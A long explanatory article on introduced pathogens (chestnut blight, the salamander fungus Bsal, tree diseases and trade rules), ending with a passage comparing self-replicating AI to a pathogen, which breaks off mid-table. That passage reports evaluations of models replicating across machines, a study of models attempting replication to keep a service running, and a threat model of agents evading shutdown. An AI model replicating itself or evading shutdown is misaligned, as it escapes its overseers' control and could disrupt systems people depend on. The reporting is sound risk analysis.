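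The moth *Ectoedemia castaneae* may never have been a separate species. *Revised classification and catalogue of global Nepticulidae and Opostegidae* (van Nieukerken, Doorenweerd and colleagues, 2016) merged it into *Zimmermannia bosquella*, according to the Moth Photographers Group. Biologists first described *Z. bosquella* from Texas, outside the American chestnut's range, so it can't depend on the tree.

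Other insects also depended less on American chestnut than their records suggested. When Opler surveyed chestnuts in Fairfax County, Virginia, in 1976 and 1977, most of the leaf-mining moths on American chestnut also ate Japanese chestnut and chinkapin, a smaller native relative. The chestnut mining bee, which researchers had thought extinct, turned up on a chinkapin in 2018, according to CAI's *Rediscovering the Chestnut Mining Bee* (2026).

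The University of Memphis' *Beetle Believed to be Extinct Rediscovered by UofM Researchers* explains that the greater chestnut weevil had been a standard example of coextinction, the loss of a species because its host declined. The last known specimen dated from 1997, and Charles and McKenna found no weevils on the 61 trees they examined. In about 2023, a visitor to Longwood Gardens photographed a weevil on a hybrid chestnut. Charles collected larvae from the nuts there and matched their DNA to that of museum specimens. The weevil also survives in Delaware and Virginia. Santos and Charles think that planted chestnuts, including hybrids, helped it survive.

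Four of the seven moths are still missing, but the number of lost insects could be higher because nobody made a thorough list before the blight. Kula and Shockley found published records of 157 insect species on American chestnut. An old government card index, with records from as early as 1899, listed insects that were not in the published papers.

### A virus that weakens the fungus

The blight reached Italy in the 1930s, but many European chestnuts survived. In the early 1950s foresters noticed that some cankers were healing. The fungus in them carried a virus that slowed its growth, so the cankers stayed shallow and the trees could seal them off. Biologists call this weakening hypovirulence.

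The virus spreads mainly when two strains of the fungus touch and fuse. Strains fuse properly only if they match at a set of genes that the fungus uses to tell its own tissue from that of other strains. Six of these genes with two versions each would allow 2⁶, or 64, types. Many European populations contain only a few types, while American populations usually contain many more.

Whether the virus spreads can depend on the number of types. Suppose each canker with the virus comes into contact with eight cankers without it. If there are four equally common types, two of the eight will match on average, so the virus in effect has a reproduction number of 2 and spreads. If there are 20 equally common types, only 0.4 will match on average, so the reproduction number is 0.4 and the virus dies out. Real strains sometimes pass the virus to a mismatched neighbour, so the barrier is not quite this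 strict.

Other differences helped Europe. European chestnuts are less susceptible to blight, which gives the virus more time to reach a canker before the tree dies. Many grow in orchards, where people can apply weakened strains of the fungus by hand. The virus doesn't enter the spores that the fungus makes by sexual reproduction. These spores travel on the wind and can start new, virus-free cankers. Some chestnut groves in Michigan have recovered with the help of naturally occurring viruses, but most American forests have not.

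Insects might carry weakened strains from tree to tree. Opler thought the clearwing moth was the most obvious candidate, although it seemed to be extinct at the time. Kula and Shockley report that a 1984 survey in Kentucky identified 35 insect species that might carry the fungus, nearly all of them beetles. But an insect that delivers a weakened strain can't make it fuse with a strain of a different type.

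### Breeding in resistance

Chinese chestnuts resist the blight, but they are usually shorter and more spreading, and they compete poorly in American forests. Breeders therefore cross the two species, select the most resistant offspring and cross those with American chestnuts again. Each backcross halves the average Chinese share, from a half to a quarter, then an eighth, then a sixteenth. Kula and Shockley describe "restoration chestnuts" that are about 6% Chinese, while Santos and Charles describe advanced trees at Longwood that are about seven-eighths American.

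The method works best if only two or three genes provide the resistance. A hybrid with one copy of each gene passes each one to half its offspring. With three unlinked genes, one seedling in eight inherits all of them, and breeders can find one by testing a few dozen, but with ten genes only one seedling in 1,024 inherits them all.

Genetic studies have since found that many genes contribute to blight resistance, and that trees with more American chestnut ancestry tend to be less resistant. Breeders can use DNA tests to choose better parents, but they may have to accept more Chinese chestnut ancestry than they had planned.

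### The Darling chestnut

Genetic engineers have tried to avoid this trade-off by adding a single wheat gene to the American chestnut. The gene codes for an enzyme that breaks down the oxalic acid the fungus makes. The fungus can still infect the tree but should do less damage, so the tree is tolerant rather than resistant.

SUNY ESF, a state forestry college in Syracuse, New York, developed the engineered chestnuts. It first planted them in field trials in 2006 and announced a line called Darling 58 in 2015, according to Woodworking Network's *University seeks comments on genetically-grown chestnut trees for federal review*. The trees in a line all descend from one engineered cell, and the new gene sits at a different place in each line. In January 2020, the college asked the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) to deregulate Darling 58.

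In 2023 researchers discovered that the trees they had been testing belonged to another line, Darling 54. SUNY ESF corrected the name in August 2024 in a revised version of Newhouse (2020), *Petition for Determination of Nonregulated Status for Blight-Tolerant Darling 54 American Chestnut*.

The American Chestnut Foundation had supported the project but stopped developing the trees in December 2023, after testing Darling 54's offspring for about five years (The American Chestnut Foundation, 2025). It reported that the offspring's blight tolerance varied widely and that they grew and survived less well than it had hoped.

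Taylor, Petermann and Lee (2026), in *USDA Approves Defective GMO Tree for Release into Wild Forests*, object that researchers spent seven years testing the wrong tree. The mix-up is a good reason to check the project's records, but it doesn't make the field trials worthless. If the trees were Darling 54 all along, the results describe the line that SUNY ESF now wants to release, so the poor results are a stronger objection than the wrong label.

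The wheat gene's position in Darling 54 may be part of the problem, because it interrupts one of the chestnut's own genes. A tree that inherits the insertion from one parent still has a working copy of that gene from the other. But when it breeds with a wild chestnut, only about half the offspring inherit the blight tolerance. For all of them to inherit it, the engineered tree would need the insertion from both parents, which would leave it with no working copy of the interrupted gene.

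USDA (2026) deregulated Darling 54 on 27 August, after finding it unlikely to pose a greater plant pest risk than an ordinary chestnut. The decision concerns the risk to other plants, so it isn't evidence that the trees will thrive in a forest. The Environmental Protection Agency still has to complete its review before the public can plant them, according to SUNY ESF's *USDA Approval Advances Efforts to Restore the American Chestnut* (2026).

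Andrew Newhouse, who directs the project, says the Darling trees tolerate blight better than any other fully American chestnuts his team has tested. This and the foundation's disappointing results can both be true, because ordinary American chestnuts have so little tolerance. SUNY ESF says the trees are not a complete solution and need further improvement. Where root rot is present, they would also need resistance to it, which the wheat gene doesn't provide.

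## Can trade rules keep new wildlife and forest diseases out?

Trade rules can sharply reduce the number of infected animals and plants that cross a border, but most rules cover only diseases that biologists have already identified. The salamander fungus Bsal is an unusual case because the United States and Canada restricted the animals that carry it before anyone had found it in North America. Governments have usually acted against forest diseases after the trees began to die.

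### How Bsal reached Europe

The fire salamander, a black and yellow amphibian of European woodland, began vanishing from the Netherlands before anyone knew why. Martel and colleagues isolated the fungus responsible and described it in 2013 in *Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans sp. nov. causes lethal chytridiomycosis in amphibians*. By then researchers had taken surviving Dutch salamanders into captivity, as Imperial College London's *Fire salamanders under threat from deadly skin-eating fungus* reports. *Expanding Distribution of Lethal Amphibian Fungus Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans in Europe* (2016) reports that one Dutch population fell by 99.9% within seven years of the fungus's supposed arrival.

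Martel, Blooi and colleagues tested 5,391 wild amphibians from four continents to find out where Bsal came from (*Recent introduction of a chytrid fungus endangers Western Palearctic salamanders*, 2014). They found the fungus in Thailand, Vietnam and Japan, where the animals had no obvious disease, and in the Netherlands and Belgium, where salamanders were dying. They also found it on a museum specimen, more than 150 years old, of an Asian newt. A larger survey in Vietnam supports an Asian origin. Laking, Ngo and colleagues found Bsal in about 3% of 583 salamanders, and the infected animals were in no worse condition than the others (*Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans is the predominant chytrid fungus in Vietnamese salamanders*, 2017).

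Martel's team also exposed captive animals to the fungus Bsal. Of 44 salamanders and newts from Europe and neighbouring regions, 41 soon died. Some Asian newts cleared the infection, while others carried it for at least five months. A dealer could therefore sell an infected Asian newt without noticing anything wrong. The team found Bsal on three captive newts of a Vietnamese species, and two of the three had entered Europe in 2010.

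### Why the deaths continue when salamanders are scarce

Researchers followed a Belgian fire salamander population for two years and found that the fungal outbreak didn't fade as the animals became scarce. Such populations can lose over 90% of their animals in six months and then keep declining (Pasmans, 2017, *How a fungus causes the collapse of salamander populations*).

One reason is that frogs, toads and less vulnerable salamanders can carry the fungus. It also produces tough spores that last in water and soil, in addition to swimming spores like those of Bd. The last few fire salamanders can catch it from any of these sources. The fungus remained just as deadly after two years, and the surviving salamanders showed no sign of resistance. Repeated vaccination also failed to protect them.

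Adults catch Bsal more often than young salamanders do, perhaps because adults meet to mate and fight. The population therefore loses the animals that could breed and replace the dead. Neither vaccination nor removing every carrier looks practical in a forest, so keeping the fungus out is much easier than getting rid of it.

### How far has it spread?

Biologists have recorded more than 130 wild outbreaks of the salamander fungus *Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans*, in Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain. *Inconsistent Strategies to Mitigate the Effects of Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans, Europe* (Böning, Lötters and colleagues, 2026) gives the fungus's natural rate of spread as 5–16 kilometres a year. Even at 16 kilometres a year, it would spread only 320 kilometres in 20 years. The Spanish outbreak, in Catalonia, is much farther than that from the others, so people probably carried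 the fungus there. Managers responded quickly and contained the Spanish outbreak, at least temporarily.

The pet trade could spread *Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans* again. *Epidemiological tracing of Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans identifies widespread infection and associated mortalities* (2018) documents the fungus in private amphibian collections. Yet Böning and colleagues found that researchers had taken about 47,000 samples from wild amphibians in Europe and only about 5,000 from captive ones.

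*Alpine salamanders at risk?* (2024) cites an assessment that put 30 of Europe's 40 salamander and newt species at high risk of at least local extinction by 2030. Known outbreaks have affected only about six native species. Böning and colleagues suspect that biologists are missing many infections, because 89% of the money for Bsal work went to the four countries with known outbreaks. That is plausible, but the fungus may also be spreading more slowly than the assessment assumed.

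### The bans that came before the disease

North America has far more salamander species to lose. In *Broad host susceptibility of North American amphibian species to Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans* (2023), researchers exposed 35 species to Bsal. Bsal infected 74% of the species and killed animals in 35%. They also predicted that an invasion could eliminate more than 80 salamander species in the United States.

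In January 2016 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service banned imports of 20 genera of salamanders, containing 201 species, to keep out salamander chytrid fungus. It acted under the Lacey Act, which lets the agency list wild animals as "injurious" if they threaten other wildlife. Because the agency issued an interim rule, the ban took effect 15 days after publication, and the public could comment only afterwards. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Injurious Wildlife Species; Listing Salamanders Due to Risk of Salamander Chytrid Fungus* (2025) made the rule final nine years later.

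The 2025 document also added 16 genera through a second interim rule. These genera contain about 164 species, according to *ALERT* (2025), a notice from the US Association of Reptile Keepers (USARK). The agency lists a whole genus if at least one of its species can carry Bsal and there is no conclusive evidence that others can't. It doesn't list a genus that nobody has tested. Zoos, scientists, teachers and doctors can apply for permits.

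The list includes native American salamanders because they can also bring in foreign diseases. Breeders abroad raise some American species and ship them back to the United States.

Canada has a simpler rule. In 2017 it banned imports of all salamanders and newts, alive or dead, so officials don't have to work out which genus an animal belongs to. Switzerland also banned salamander imports as a precaution.

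The European Union already had the fungus when it introduced quarantine rules for traded salamanders in 2018. Since April 2021, its Animal Health Law has also required member states to look for Bsal and prevent its spread. Bsal is the only one of the law's 64 listed diseases that affects wildlife alone. Böning and colleagues describe enforcement as limited or non-existent, with almost no action at most infected wild sites. They estimate that the EU spent about €900,000 on controlling Bsal between 2014 and 2023, compared with €215 million on African swine fever, which also kills farmed pigs.

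### Does the absence of Bsal show that the bans worked?

In July 2026 Böning and colleagues still described the United States as free of known Bsal. There is good evidence that the fungus is at least rare there. One survey took 11,189 samples at 594 sites in 35 states and one in Mexico, and found no Bsal. If the fungus had been at one site in 200, and the tests always detected it, a random survey of that size would have had only about a 5% chance of missing it. The survey could still have missed a few infected streams.

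The evidence from pet businesses is weaker. Viadanna, Brinkman and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence of Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis, B. salamandrivorans, and Ranavirus*, sent test kits to volunteers and received 107 samples from 15 businesses. Including an earlier pilot, they had results from 23 businesses and found Bsal in none of them. They estimated that at most 4.9% of businesses had the fungus, but their model started by assuming it was rare. Without that assumption, 23 clean businesses would be compatible with a rate as high as 12%. The study also left out businesses that got more than a tenth of their amphibians from imports, which are the most likely to receive the fungus.

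The 2016 ban clearly reduced the legal trade. The Fish and Wildlife Service expected that, without the ban, about 217,000 of the listed salamanders would be imported each year. Records show 1,058 in 2016 and fewer than 200 a year from 2017 to 2021, nearly all for science. The trade was shrinking before the ban but fell abruptly after it, while imports of other amphibians rose. The records can't show how many animals smugglers brought in.

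It is much harder to show that the ban kept Bsal out, because the fungus hadn't become established before the ban either. Americans imported more than 2.3 million fire-bellied newts, an Asian species, between 2001 and 2009. Martel and colleagues found Bsal in three of 2,335 samples from captive and traded amphibians. At that rate, about 3,000 of the imported newts would have been infected. The true number could be far lower, since the three infected animals were of another species, but the calculation suggests that an infected import doesn't often start an outbreak.

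If the risk of an outbreak without the ban were 10% a year, there would still be a 35% chance of ten years without one, so a decade without outbreaks is weak evidence that the ban worked. But the 65% chance of at least one outbreak in that time would be a strong reason to have the ban. The case for the ban depends more on the size of that risk and the fall in imports than on the absence of outbreaks.

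The 2016 ban also left out frogs, because Martel's team had concluded in 2014 that Bsal infected only salamanders and newts. Researchers later found that several kinds of frog can carry it too. From 2016 to 2021, more than 80% of the live amphibians entering the United States belonged to genera with at least one known carrier, and most of those were frogs from Taiwan, where Bsal lives in the wild. That figure may overstate the danger, because the American bullfrog, one of the most heavily traded of these frogs, appears to resist the fungus.

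Tiffany Yap of the Center for Biological Diversity, a conservation group, told Mongabay (2018) that more had to be done to protect salamanders from international trade. The Fish and Wildlife Service can't use the Lacey Act to ban contaminated water or plants, although either could carry spores.

### What traders object to

Import bans are unpopular in the pet trade, according to The Wildlife Society's *Q&A* with Gia Haddock, who studied the industry's views. The Fish and Wildlife Service received 280 public comments on its 2016 rule, many from breeders and hobbyists.

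Some argued that a ban was unnecessary because heat can cure infected animals in captivity. The agency replied that nobody had standardised the treatment for every species or could ensure that all importers used it. It also rejected health certificates because tests can miss infections, laboratories might not have enough capacity, and the agency lacked the staff to inspect shipments. It left open the possibility of accepting certificates if these problems are solved, and has long accepted them for imported salmon.

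Other commenters said that captive-bred salamanders were healthier than wild ones and should be exempt. The agency answered that the commenters had supplied no evidence and that the law didn't allow it to make that distinction. Captive-bred animals can still be infected, and private collections in Europe have had outbreaks. But a breeder who tests every animal can fairly complain that the rule treats tested and untested stock alike.

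The sharpest dispute was over sales between American states. The agency had estimated that the original rule would affect at least 338 domestically bred salamanders a year. But in an online survey by the hobbyist website Caudata.org, just 797 respondents reported shipping 25,649 across state lines. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that the Lacey Act doesn't prohibit movement among the 49 continental states, which removed most of the burden on breeders. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Ban on Importation and Interstate Transport of 36 Genera of Salamanders* (2025) confirms that such movement is still legal. If Bsal arrives, the ban therefore won't stop people from sending infected salamanders they legally own from state to state.

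Traders also warned that a ban would remove their reason to pay for research on testing and treatment. That argument applies best to frogs, which importers can still sell. Böning and colleagues cite a survey in which American customers said they would pay 75% more for an amphibian free of Bsal and other pathogens. A new non-profit is starting a certification scheme, which will be a better test of demand than the survey because people often pay less than they say they will.

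### How nursery plants and timber carry tree diseases

People ship trees to new continents as seedlings, logs and packing crates, which can carry diseases with them. Chestnut blight travelled on nursery trees, and several other diseases have spread in much the same way.

| Disease | Cause | How people moved it | Toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| White pine blister rust | *Cronartium ribicola*, a fungus | Pine seedlings | Heavy losses of white pines across North America |
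| Dutch elm disease | *Ophiostoma* fungi, carried by bark beetles | Elm logs with the bark on | Tens of millions of elms in Europe and North America |
| Sudden oak death | *Phytophthora ramorum*, a fungus-like water mould | Rhododendrons, camellias and other garden plants | Millions of oaks and tanoaks in California and Oregon |
| Ash dieback | *Hymenoscyphus fraxineus*, a fungus | Young ash trees | Most of the ash trees in some European woods |
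| Myrtle rust | *Austropuccinia psidii*, a fungus | Probably live plants or cut foliage | Several Australian rainforest trees close to extinction |

White pine blister rust, an Asian disease, reached North America in about 1900 on seedlings of eastern white pine, an American tree. European nurseries could raise the pines more cheaply, so American foresters bought them from Germany and France, and the seedlings caught the rust, which was already in Europe. Congress responded with the Plant Quarantine Act of 1912, but the rust was already established. Foreign breeders who now raise American salamanders create the same kind of risk, because the animals could bring a foreign disease back with them.

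Dutch elm disease arrived twice in Britain. The first epidemic, in the 1920s, killed a minority of the elms and then subsided. In the 1960s a related but much deadlier fungus arrived on elm logs from Canada and killed most of the country's mature elms. A country that already has a disease can still suffer from importing a close relative of the pathogen, as with the different strains of Bd.

Garden plants are especially good at carrying diseases because they are sold alive, often with soil around their roots. *Phytophthora ramorum* can kill a tanoak but may cause only a few leaf spots on a camellia. In 2004 American officials traced infected camellias from one large Californian nursery to garden centres in many other states.

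In *Live plant imports* (2012), Liebhold and colleagues estimated that nearly 70% of the damaging forest insects and pathogens that became established in the United States between 1860 and 2006 most likely arrived on live plants. They had to infer the route for many of the older arrivals, but inspection results agree with the estimate. When officials thoroughly examined a random sample of plant shipments, about 12% contained a pest that the rules were meant to keep out. Routine inspections appeared to miss roughly 72% of the infested shipments.

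Inspectors can miss infected plants when they check only a sample of a shipment. Suppose that ten plants in a shipment of 1,000 are infected and an inspector looks at 20 chosen at random. Even an inspector who recognises every infected plant they look at has about an 82% chance of missing all ten. An inspector who looks at all 1,000 can still miss a fungus that is hidden in the roots or suppressed by a fungicide.

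### The trees that myrtle rust may end

Unlike chestnut blight, which attacked a single dominant tree and spared its roots, myrtle rust can infect hundreds of species in the myrtle family, which includes eucalypts, paperbarks and many rainforest trees. The fungus comes from South America, and biologists first found it in Australia in 2010, on the coast north of Sydney.

Myrtle rust infects young leaves and shoots, and in some species flowers and fruit. A tree can replace its new growth a few times, but repeated infections use up its reserves. Trees that survive may produce no seed, and the rust kills seedlings and the suckers that grow from the roots. The last adults can therefore live for years after the population has stopped reproducing.

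In *Unprecedented extinction of tree species by fungal disease* (2021), Fensham and Radford-Smith surveyed vulnerable species in eastern Australia and predicted that 16 rainforest tree species would become extinct in the wild within a generation. The most vulnerable trees share forests with more tolerant relatives, which act as a reservoir for the rust.

The figure is a forecast, and the 2010 forecast for little brown bats proved too pessimistic because deaths slowed. The same could happen here if some trees have inherited resistance. But a tree that no longer produces seed can't pass on its resistance, so conservationists are growing cuttings in places where they can control the rust.

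Investigators never established how myrtle rust entered Australia. It reached New Zealand in 2017, probably as spores on the wind from Australia. No New Zealand trade rule could have prevented that, although a better Australian one might have.

### Which rules work best?

Governments use four main kinds of rule, often together.

| Rule | What it does | Evidence of effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
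| List of banned species | Allows everything except named species | US imports of listed salamanders fell by more than 99% | Misses carriers that nobody has tested |
| List of permitted species | Bans everything that officials have not approved | New plant diseases levelled off in New Zealand as trade grew, under several rules together | An approved species can carry an unknown disease |
| Quarantine | Holds animals or plants until illness would appear | Works well for diseases with quick, obvious symptoms | Misses healthy-looking carriers |
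| Heat treatment | Kills organisms inside wood | Infested packaging fell by 36–52% at US ports | Would kill live plants |

Banned and permitted lists differ in who bears the burden of proof. Under a banned list, officials need evidence that a species is dangerous before they can stop its import. Mole salamanders, a large American genus, stayed off the 2016 list because the species tested by then had seemed resistant. Importers could legally bring them in until 2025, when the agency banned them after later experiments showed that some could carry Bsal.

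Under a permitted list, importers have to wait until a species is approved. Australia allows people to import only the live animals on an approved list. Since December 2019 the EU has provisionally banned 35 kinds of plant, mostly popular trees and shrubs, until scientists assess the risk. In the United States, the Fish and Wildlife Service's draft estimate was that banning every salamander would cost $4 million, compared with $3.8 million for banning the 20 genera, but the agency said it couldn't list animals without evidence against them.

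New Zealand provides some of the best long-term evidence on plant diseases. *Import volumes and biosecurity interventions shape the arrival rate of fungal pathogens* (Sikes and colleagues, 2018) uses records going back to the 1880s. New fungal diseases arrived faster and faster until about 1980, then the rate levelled off even though imports kept growing. Arrivals slowed for crops and pasture plants but increased for forestry and fruit trees. Border controls seem to help, but the study can't separate the effect of permitted lists from that of inspections and quarantine.

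How well quarantine works depends on the animal as well as the disease. Most of the European salamanders in Martel's experiments would have died during a six-week quarantine, but an Asian newt that carried Bsal for five months could have passed through looking healthy. Officials therefore also have to test such animals, and they need to know which organism to test for.

ISPM 15, an international standard adopted in 2002, requires exporters to treat the wood in pallets and crates. They usually heat it until its core has been at 56 °C for 30 minutes, though the standard also allows fumigation. Heating kills most insects and many other organisms, whether or not anyone has identified them. Approved packaging carries a stamp, so inspectors don't have to search each pallet.

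*Effectiveness of the International Phytosanitary Standard ISPM No. 15* (Haack and colleagues, 2014) compared inspections at US ports before and after the country adopted the standard in 2005–06. The share of shipments with live wood-boring pests in their packaging fell by 36–52%, to about one in 1,000. At that rate, a port that receives a million such shipments would still get about 1,000 with live pests. The drop was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis. Some exporters had begun treating their wood before 2005, which would make the standard look less effective than it was. Others may have used fake stamps or treated the wood badly.

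### Why lists fail against unknown organisms

Officials can't ban or test for an organism that nobody has described. Bd had been killing frogs for decades before biologists discovered it in 1998. *Phytophthora ramorum* was killing Californian trees by the mid-1990s but had no name until 2001. Mycologists have named roughly 150,000 fungi and estimate that at least two million exist, so most possible invaders are missing from every list of regulated species.

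Import bans can come too late when a pathogen is unidentified or misidentified. Ash trees began dying in Poland in the early 1990s, but researchers did not describe the fungus responsible until 2006. In 2009 they wrongly identified it as a form of a harmless fungus already common across Europe. That year British nurseries asked the government to ban ash imports. Officials declined, partly because countries don't normally quarantine a native organism. Genetic tests then showed that the fungus killing the trees was a separate species from East Asia. Britain banned ash imports in October 2012, after inspectors found infected young trees from the Netherlands.

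An earlier ban might not have kept the disease out. Researchers later dated the deaths of some ash trees in England and concluded that the fungus had been there since about 2004. Its spores can also cross the sea on the wind. But the large numbers of imported ash that nurseries planted in the years before the ban probably helped the disease reach new areas sooner.

International trade law also makes it harder to keep new diseases out, because World Trade Organization rules require countries to justify health restrictions with scientific evidence. Countries can take temporary measures when the evidence is insufficient, but they still have to explain what danger they are guarding against. That is difficult if the pathogen is unknown and its usual hosts look healthy.

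The best protection against unknown diseases is therefore to restrict the ways they travel. Countries can treat all wood packaging, refuse plants in soil, or import seeds and laboratory-grown tissue instead of whole trees. Seeds can carry diseases too, but far fewer than potted trees. Canada's ban on all salamander imports would also block a salamander disease that nobody has discovered yet.

Biologists can also look for threats before they reach a new continent. In sentinel plantings, biologists grow trees from one continent on another and record what attacks them. For example, European oaks planted in China can reveal a local fungus that harms them but does little harm to Chinese oaks. The trees may need years to show symptoms, and a few small plots can't expose them to every fungus in the region.

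## Could self-replicating AI harm people the way a pathogen does?

Self-replicating AI could harm people without aiming to, but probably less directly than a fungus kills a frog. The term means an AI system that can copy itself to other computers and keep the copies running without human help. The copies would run on computers rather than grow in people's bodies, so most of the harm would come from damage to something people rely on.

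The argument for taking this seriously has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Copies that spread faster than people remove them will persist.
2. A system can spread without any intention of harming people.
3. Spreading can use up or disrupt things that people depend on.
4. Self-replicating AI could therefore badly harm people who were never its target.

The conclusion is only that such harm is possible. How likely it is depends on how well AI systems can copy themselves, how quickly people would remove the copies, and how much damage the copies would do in the meantime.

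### Do copies that spread persist?

Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM published an epidemic model of computer viruses in 1991. In *Computer Viruses* (1995), White, Kephart and Chess compared this kind of model with six years of records from several hundred thousand PCs. Each day in the model, an infected computer may infect another, and its owner may find and remove the virus. A virus can become common only if it spreads faster than owners remove it, so R0, the infection rate divided by the removal rate, must be above 1, as with any disease.

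Unlike a frog that dies of Bd, a computer can be cleaned, used again and reinfected with the same virus. New infections and removals of the virus therefore come into balance. In the simplest version of the model, this happens when the infected share of computers is 1 − 1/R0, so a virus with an R0 of 5 would settle at 80%.

The real figures were far lower. Well-prepared organisations had about one virus incident per 1,000 PCs every three months, and fewer than a tenth of known viruses had ever appeared in an incident. Kephart and White's *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) attributed this partly to viruses that were below the epidemic threshold. People also tended to share software within small groups, so a virus kept reaching computers that already had it.

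The internet may have weakened this protection. In 2001 the physicists Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani concluded that the internet has no epidemic threshold, according to Physics World's *Internet aids the spread of computer viruses*. APS Physics' *Internet Plagues Spread Rapidly* explains that one server can pass a virus to many computers at once. If a virus has a 1% chance of crossing each connection, a computer with ten connections would infect 0.1 others on average, while a server with 10,000 would infect about 100.

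Another researcher, Lloyd, pointed out in eWeek's *Under the Microscope* that computers in this model can catch the virus again and keep spreading it. A lasting fix would prevent that, as immunity does in animals.

The first premise is therefore sound, but many self-copying programs never spread fast enough for it to apply. It would apply to an AI system only if the system were good at copying itself.

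### How well can AI systems copy themselves?

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute separately tested the skills an AI would need to replicate itself, using a set of tasks called RepliBench. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given ten tries, had a success rate above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. With ten tries, even a model that succeeds on only 7% of single attempts has about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models did well at obtaining computing power but had more mixed results on other tasks.

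Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole process in one run. A run succeeded if the new copy was working at the end. The test machines were deliberately easy targets with no defences.

| Model | What it copied | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Another model | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Another model | 16% | 14% |
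| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Another model | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Another model | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Another model | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% | 27% |

The improvement from 6% to 81% in nine months is striking, but the Claude and GPT models were copying another model rather than themselves. They run on their developers' computers and had no access to their own weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. They copied Qwen3.5-122B, whose weights anyone can download, so the copies would have had Qwen's lower success rate.

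A copy's R0 is its success rate multiplied by the number of attempts it makes before someone removes it. At 19%, a copy would need more than five attempts for R0 to exceed 1. Qwen3.5-122B's copies succeeded less often against later targets, at 9% and then 6%, so they would need 12 and then 17 attempts. Ordinary computers with working defences should be even harder to copy onto. In a separate demonstration, however, a Qwen model produced a chain of three working copies in 2 hours 41 minutes with no human help after the start.

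Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated the evidence for autonomous replication as "Speculative" because the two studies they assessed had conflicting results. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability that AI systems can replicate. It also covers only models available by mid-2025, before most of the improvement shown in the table.

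A model may be able to replicate without tending to do so. Air and colleagues told the models to copy themselves or another model. They cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tested attempted to replicate when under pressure to keep a service running. The UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts, although success on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

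Developers have given self-replication less weight in their safety policies. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic no longer counts it among the abilities that trigger a particular level of safeguards, and that OpenAI has moved it to a research category that doesn't delay a model's release.

### Does spreading require an intent to harm?

The Morris worm shows that a program can spread and cause harm that its creator didn't intend. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released the worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, on the early internet on 2 November 1988. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, he wanted it to spread widely but use little computer time, so it checked whether a computer already had a copy. Morris worried that people would block the worm by making their computers falsely show that they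 had one, so he made it copy itself one time in seven even when a computer appeared to have a copy.

He had badly underestimated how often the worm would return to the same computer. After 70 such checks, a machine would have about ten extra copies, all competing for its processing time. Spafford (1991) reports in *The Internet Worm Incident* that one machine in Chicago recorded more than 225 attempted infections in one night. Many computers slowed to a halt or crashed.

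Spafford found no instructions in the worm to damage computers, but also no built-in way to stop it. Morris told the jury, "I couldn't control it," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Student Tells How 'Worm' Went Wild* (1990). The worm had no motives of its own, and Spafford warned against guessing Morris's from the code alone. The appeals court upheld his conviction because the law required only that he meant to enter the computers without permission, not that he meant to cause a loss.

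However, Morris deliberately built the worm to spread and avoid detection, so the case doesn't show that a program would acquire those abilities without someone designing them in.

Natural selection is one way self-replicating AI could come to harm people, as Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). If AI systems differ and some leave more copies or successors than others, the traits that helped them spread will become more common. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and predicts that selection will favour "selfish" traits, meaning those that expand AI's influence at people's expense. Its examples include an AI that helps people build more intelligent systems that they understand less well. Such an AI could spread because people find it useful, even if it has no goals of its own.

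Selection can also favour less disruptive programs, because people remove the ones that cause trouble. White and colleagues describe an example from the early 1990s. Many viruses that infected program files stopped Windows from starting, so users had to get rid of them, even if they didn't know a virus was to blame. Viruses that infected the start-up section of a disk usually let Windows run normally, so users had no reason to look for them. By mid-1995 these start-up viruses caused nearly 90% of incidents. An AI system under the same pressure might become less harmful, or just harder to notice.

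In 2024 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described a "rogue replication" threat model in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. These agents might not intend to harm anyone, but they would act more purposefully than the Morris worm, which was much more like a fungus.

### Could the copies disrupt what people depend on?

Copies of an AI need processors, memory and electricity that people are using for other things. If a service normally uses 80% of its computers' capacity, it can't handle its normal load once copies take more than 20%. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) lists excessive use of resources and disruption of critical services among the risks of self-replication.

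The Morris worm did this, but the damage was limited. Dealing with it cost from $200 to more than $53,000 per site. The Los Angeles Times estimated that it paralysed 6,000 computers, about 10% of the 60,000 then connected, whereas Spafford put the share below 5%. Most machines were back online within a week.

A similar overload today could do more harm, because hospitals, banks and power companies depend on computers far more than they did in 1988. The harm would depend on which computers the copies reached and whether staff could switch to backups before anyone was hurt. Overloading a research laboratory's computers might delay some experiments, but overloading a hospital's could delay urgent treatment.

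Past warnings about computer viruses are a reason to be cautious about predicting widespread harm. In early 1992, news reports predicted that the Michelangelo virus would wipe data from hundreds of thousands or even millions of computers on 6 March. White and colleagues, whose records had already shown that the virus was uncommon, write that in most places it was hard to find a single confirmed case. A destructive program can do little harm overall if it reaches few computers.

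The third premise is therefore true for temporary disruption. The step from temporary disruption to "badly harm" is the weakest part of the argument. Copies would have to reach essential systems, take up enough capacity to stop them working, and stay there longer than people can manage without those systems. No computer worm or virus has yet done this on a scale that threatened a large part of humanity.

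### Who or what is the host?

Most parts of a disease have a rough counterpart in self-replicating AI.

| Part of a disease | Example | AI counterpart | Main difference |
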